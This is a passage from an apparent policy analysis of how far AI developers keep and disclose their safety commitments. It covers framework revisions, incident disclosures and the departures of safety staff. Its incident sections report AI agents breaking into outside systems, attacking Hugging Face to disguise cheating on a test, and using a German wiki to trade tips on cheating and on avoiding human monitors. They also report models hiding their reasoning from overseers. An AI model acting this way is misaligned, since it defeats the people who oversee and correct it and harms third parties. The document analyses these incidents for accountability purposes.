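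The change had no obvious consequence under California's SB 53 either. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to put their ambitious promises in other documents.

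Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records some changes that strengthened its commitments and others that weakened them. In April the company wrote that it might pause even where neither of its two promises required it, and it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated the work but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a supervisor still relying on the February text that summer would have been using an outdated version. Developers also make some changes without announcing them, which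 a supervisor can easily miss.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their commitments conditional a year earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

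OpenAI is easier to hold to its clause, because an unacknowledged reduction would breach it. Google DeepMind's wording is so open-ended that almost any departure could fit within it.

All three companies' conditions are understandable, since few firms will accept a large loss that achieves nothing. But together they mean one careless developer could lead several careful ones to loosen their safeguards. A law binding every developer would remove that excuse, and Anthropic itself writes that the best way to apply its industry recommendations would be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

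### The Summer 2026 index and the statement against Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine developers on 37 indicators for its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and argued that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

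There are reasons to treat the grades with some caution. The institute chose the panel, and several of its members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Four companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave customers to add safety controls.

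The index's reviewers graded companies against an absolute standard rather than against their own promises, so a developer could keep every promise and still fail. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six categories, but the same reviewers urged it to reverse its retreat on pausing.

The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. His description is harsher than the wording of Anthropic's policy, but the policy does allow the company to release a model that poses a high absolute risk if it judges that the benefits justify the release.

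In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

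Anthropic had already published its answer to both complaints. It argues that a careful developer makes the world safer by staying at the frontier than by dropping out, and its July policy says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it. The first point is a judgment about strategy that outsiders can dispute but not easily test. The second is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but Anthropic could comply by considering a pause and deciding against it, so a regulator cannot hold the company to it. The statement adds little new evidence of a breach, but the range of its signatories suggests that Anthropic's explanation failed to reassure many of the people best placed to understand it.

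### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

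1. internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
2. an internal team to make sure those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

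The government has followed up on the agreement more actively than it did on the 2023 commitments. In October its AI task force began work and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December the White House published dates for the companies' next steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dates has arrived yet, so the companies have neither kept nor broken this part of the agreement.

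| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | How easily an outsider could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Fairly easily, though an existing team might qualify |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easily |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Easily |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | With difficulty, because the standards are internal |
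| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Hardly at all, because the company need only try |

The dates go some way towards what Wang and colleagues had recommended. But Stan reports no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit never ends. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, Fortune). Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor and writes the standards, a clean audit in 2027 will be only modest evidence that its models are safe.

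## What AI developers disclose and what they leave out

A supervisor who doubts a developer's competence can ask for its test results, and one who doubts its motives can ask who profits from a decision, but both depend on honest answers. A supervisor can object to a weak safeguard only if the company discloses its failings. Candour therefore matters more than competence or motives, particularly in AI, where a dangerous failure can happen during internal testing, before any customer could complain.

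A supervisor can also punish candour by accident. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One notices eight and reports them all, while the other notices two and reports one. A supervisor who only counted reports would think the careless, secretive company was eight times safer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make the related point that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

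The public also sees less than regulators do. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send California confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The discussion below covers public disclosure, which is the only part outsiders can check.

### Changes that readers would miss

Safety frameworks can leave it unclear what a developer has committed to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible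 adaptation from a weakened commitment.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, set out to measure the problem. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the same kind of framework from twelve developers, along with the changelogs and announcements they had published. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, from firm promises to statements that a company "may" do something. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of these:

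- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn by reading only the developer's own account of the revision. If that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account pointed to the commitment, or to a general class of commitments, without revealing what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate then has two versions:

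strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% counted as silent under the strict test and 30% under the lenient one. The four revisions without an account were all by xAI.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
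|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's February 2026 move from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which it gave up its promise to pause, shows how the measure works. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 26 added a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 56 weakened one, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Anthropic's account fully identified 28 of the changes, pointed vaguely to 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate counts both the vague and the missing changes, which gives 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the missing ones, which gives 27/86, or 31%.

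In its announcement, Anthropic explained the end of its pause promise at length. It did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now appeared in the separate document it had written to comply with California's law. The rate counts every change equally, which makes Anthropic look less candid than it was about the most important change. Anthropic is also the only developer that publishes redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, though it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

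Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48%, so the frameworks may not have become weaker overall.

More worryingly, developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI added a footnote saying that modified versions of a model below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety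 measures, but left this out of a twelve-item changelog. The changelog did disclose the new clause tying OpenAI's safeguards to those of its rivals.

#### How far to trust the figures

Versions of Anthropic's Claude did most of the coding, and Zhu, who designed the study, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Zhu also had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty changes. Their coding largely matched the study's on which changes were material, but much less on how fully developers had announced them. Nearly all the differences were over whether a general mention counted as an announcement, so the strict figure of 64% is less certain than the lenient one.

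The result also depends on the unit counted. If Zhu counts changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same count for banks or airlines, so AI developers may be no worse than other firms at describing their revisions.

Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Changelog writers may simply be proudest of what they have added. Either way, a supervisor has much the same problem, because it cannot rely on the developer's summary and has to compare the two texts itself. The justification that California's SB 53 requires need not list every commitment affected. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference.

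### System cards and transparency indexes

System cards are meant to show outsiders how a developer tested a particular model. In 2025, developers published several of them late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House in 2023 that they would report on significant new models, so their explanations depended on how they classified these releases.

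A late report on a new frontier model may now be illegal under California's law, so what counts as a new model matters more. Google's Deep Think release in February 2026 raised that question.

A system card published on time can still leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. OpenAI disclosed that its new model Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, and that its written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Customers and regulators could both hold these admissions against the company. But The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* criticises OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding particular instances. A supervisor needs both, because an official who knows only that a model "sometimes" tries to evade oversight cannot tell whether it did so twice in a laboratory exercise or for weeks on a live system.

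Anthropic has gone further by letting outsiders criticise its reasoning. In early 2026 it gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR also reviewed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A developer that wanted only reassurance would not have arranged such a review, but METR's verdict is also a good reason not to accept a risk report merely because the company was open about it.

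The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team based mainly at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the new questions and companies added to the index that year. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

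The AI Agent Index published in February 2026 covers 30 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but a regulator relying on the public record could not distinguish those developers from ones that had run none.

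### How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

It is fairly easy for a company to be candid in documents it writes at its own pace. Candour was harder in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July they linked the company's own agents to the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

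OpenAI was therefore slow to discover its model's role in the attack, but it disclosed that role quickly once it knew. It deserves credit for this, although Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was examining the evidence, so OpenAI may have expected someone to trace it eventually. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had also just published an account of a different unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

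OpenAI's first account was incomplete. It credited the company's own security team with the discovery and did not mention any earlier warnings (OpenAI, 2026). Within three days, AI executives were publicly asking for more detail (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added information, including that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident.

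OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It disclosed that in late May one of the company's teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board. Testing then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

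This admission was damaging for OpenAI, which California later sued over the break-in. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, but a team had noticed two of them about six weeks before the attack, so hindsight is only a partial excuse. A supervisor would want to know what that team wrote at the time and whom it told. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how this had happened. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, which might show how hard its staff had pushed them to succeed.

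#### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the terms. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they asked for clearer or fuller data, so they spent six days there. They received about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

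METR's investigation was independent enough to correct OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested its models were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR found that the models had already worked out how to produce the required answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could disguise their cheating.

But the terms excluded the questions most relevant to candour. METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI ran its investigation. It could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not who at OpenAI knew about it or when.

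METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this conflict had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". According to The Decoder, METR has since set out what a proper investigation requires, including complete transcripts and interviews with staff. METR's findings about the agents are credible, partly because it was open about its limits. However, its investigations are a poor substitute for those of an investigator with a legal right to enter, because a company can decline to invite METR back.

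### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but they had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, but it had still not reached one of them when it went public three days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two organisations the company did reach had not noticed the break-ins.

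| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who first noticed the intrusion | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| What led the developer to it | Its own security alert | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time from the intrusion to the developer finding out | About ten days | Up to three months or so |
| Time from finding out to telling those affected | About a day | Three days |
| Time from finding out to telling the public | About a day | Six days |

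OpenAI was faster at every stage, but Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour. The victims in Anthropic's case did not know they had been attacked, so it had a much better chance of keeping the attacks secret. Its monitoring deserves criticism, because the transcripts had been available since April and Anthropic did not search them for attacks until a competitor had been embarrassed.

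Anthropic was less even-handed in interpreting its findings. It contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience, although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted that review. It also argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But the same post reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company and had carried on, which is evidence against that view. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also named two alignment failures. Its models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

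The August post also described embarrassing problems in Anthropic's training. Some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach them to hide what they are thinking. During a pause that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings. Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of this. Anthropic presented these problems alongside a long list of improvements, as companies usually do, but a supervisor could still use the admissions to decide what to inspect.

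In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. The company had discovered this only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the scale of the search. Anthropic's report corrected its own statement in July that its earliest incidents dated to April. A company can truthfully report everything it knows and still give a supervisor a false picture if it has not looked hard enough.

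### Why these disclosures were voluntary

It is unclear whether either company had to report its incident to an American regulator. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena write that three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model used deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials might need a detailed report to tell whether these conditions were met.

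Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon after Anthropic did. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. The disclosures are therefore better evidence of candour than legally required reports, which show only that a company obeys the law. Foo (2026) reported that, according to European officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the European Commission before going public.

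### The incident OpenAI kept quiet about

When a company admits something that makes it look bad, the admission is easy to believe, but it doesn't show that the company has admitted everything. While OpenAI was receiving credit for its openness about Hugging Face, it had not told the public about another group of its agents. For about two months in the spring, these agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, using it to swap advice on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers found the pages, and OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters reported it in early September.

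Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

OpenAI answered that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such episodes. This answer has some merit, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki, and no American law clearly required a report. But on 28 July the company had told the public that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the wiki by then. Either way, the statement could have been literally true without telling readers that the wiki episode had happened.

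Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. If that is right, the refusal is worse than the original silence. A company may reasonably be unsure which incidents to announce, but a direct question from legislators removes most of that uncertainty.

OpenAI filed a report about the hijacked German wiki with the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because European law requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A June filing would suggest that OpenAI was candid with its regulator but guarded with everyone else, while a September filing would suggest that it waited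 until journalists had the story.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is an improvement, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents to include. The one way outsiders can check for omissions is to look for incidents themselves. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who were still finding other sites where agents had gathered. If they keep finding serious incidents that OpenAI knew about and left out, a supervisor should assume that there are more.

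## What departures of safety staff tell a regulator

Outsiders can find some of what a developer leaves out of its reports, but its staff know far more, including which tests it rushed and whose warnings it ignored. So when a safety researcher publicly resigns, a regulator may wonder whether the company's practice falls short of what it publishes. But many who leave have a different complaint, and a dismissal may be better evidence of how a company treats its staff than of how it tests its models.

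### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build such systems safely. Jan Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. None of the resignations in 2026 has pointed so directly to a broken public promise.

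Staff who left that spring had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He refused to sign, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said the clause embarrassed him and OpenAI had never used it. Within days the company released most former staff from the restriction.

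Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for much more capable AI, left that October, mainly to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

### Resignations in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular commitment. The company thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Two weeks after his resignation, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause,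 but Sharma had not given that as a reason for leaving.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on OpenAI's model pricing and early safety policies, resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers or see users' conversations. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to respect those promises but feared that the revenue would later give OpenAI an incentive to override them. A regulator could test this forecast only by watching what OpenAI did next.

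Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, although he had never belonged to a safety team. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, mostly at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic in 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they trusted no one else to be careful.

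Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. OpenAI declined to comment. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought the remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting it.

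David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had led the safety team's transparency work, so he was unusually well placed to compare what the company did with what it published. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI was rushing between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power stations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI said it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. That week the company had also shelved a launch because the model failed the company's safety tests, which is some evidence of care. In the passages Constantin quotes,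 Robinson criticises how OpenAI works but does not accuse it of publishing anything false.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three other members of its safety staff, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their jobs. Tomek Korbak worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and was the company's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

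The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

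OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo praised the three researchers' work and said that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no direct answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated.

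Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives gave more detail in a letter to Altman on 29 October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had helped METR investigate the break-in. The legislators asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

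OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company investigating a break-in needs to control sensitive information, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what the researchers shared. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, but the missing messages might have helped them prove it.

The researchers also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", and that Korbak believed he was following them. If so, Korbak was in much the same position as a bank that fears its regulator will interpret a principle retrospectively. He had to judge what a developing policy allowed, and his employer later decided he had judged wrongly. Staff who see this happen will probably tell outside evaluators as little as they can, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

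In April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later said that the "leak" was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns. A similar dispute two years later suggests that OpenAI had still not made clear to its safety staff what they could share. But even a company with good safety practice might dismiss people it believed had leaked its secrets, so the dismissals alone are weak evidence that OpenAI's practice falls short of what it publishes.

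### Staff who stayed

People who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than those who remain, so a regulator should also hear from serving staff. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

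OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

Mills's report is good evidence that worry extends well beyond the people who resigned. It is weaker evidence of a gap between what companies do and what they publish, because a company that withholds a model it cannot control is doing roughly what its safety framework should require. The report's more troubling claim is that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and that several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But the sources are anonymous, so nobody outside Axios can tell how many work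 at each company or whether they include friends of those who left.

The House Democrats' letter describes a more specific warning. Citing the *New York Times*, the Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, a regulator can learn more from it than from most of the resignations, because it identifies a safeguard, a decision and a commercial reason that an investigator could check.

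### How much one resignation should count

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's practice falls short of what it publishes. Suppose also that a public resignation over safety is twice as likely when it does. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator multiplies the odds of a shortfall by that ratio:

30/70 × 2 = 60/70

Odds of 60 to 70 that the developer doesn't do what it says publicly mean a probability of 60/130, or 46%. The resignation is a good reason to ask questions, but the regulator should still think it slightly more likely than not that the developer does what it says.

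The right ratio depends on what the person leaving says. Leike complained that his team lacked something OpenAI had publicly promised it, and few people would say that of a company that had kept its word. If such a complaint is five times as likely where practice falls short, the chance that practice falls short rises to 68%. Coxon objected mainly to the race between developers, and could have made much the same objection to a company that kept every promise. A ratio of 1.2 seems more reasonable for that kind of resignation, and it raises the chance only to 34%.

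A second resignation with a ratio of 2 would raise the chance from 46% to 63% if it were independent of the first, but colleagues often react to the same event. Suppose researchers resign only after an alarming accident, which happens at 40% of developers whose practice falls short and at 20% of the others. After an accident, each of two researchers has a 50% chance of resigning. The first resignation is then twice as likely where practice falls short (20% against 10%), so it raises the chance to 46% as before. It also lets the regulator infer that there was an accident. Since the second researcher is equally likely to resign after an accident at either kind of developer, a second resignation leaves the chance at 46%.

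In practice, a second departure will usually add a little evidence, because the second person may have seen something the first did not. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise the chance from 46% to 51%.

The same reasoning applies to a resignation over a publicly known event. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI going rogue in testing, which regulators had known about since July. His resignation should change their estimate only to the extent that he knew more about that failure, or about the company's response, than they did.

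### Other explanations

AI researchers change jobs often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits and 67% of OpenAI's were still there after two years. With so many people leaving, a few will probably criticise their former employer however it behaves.

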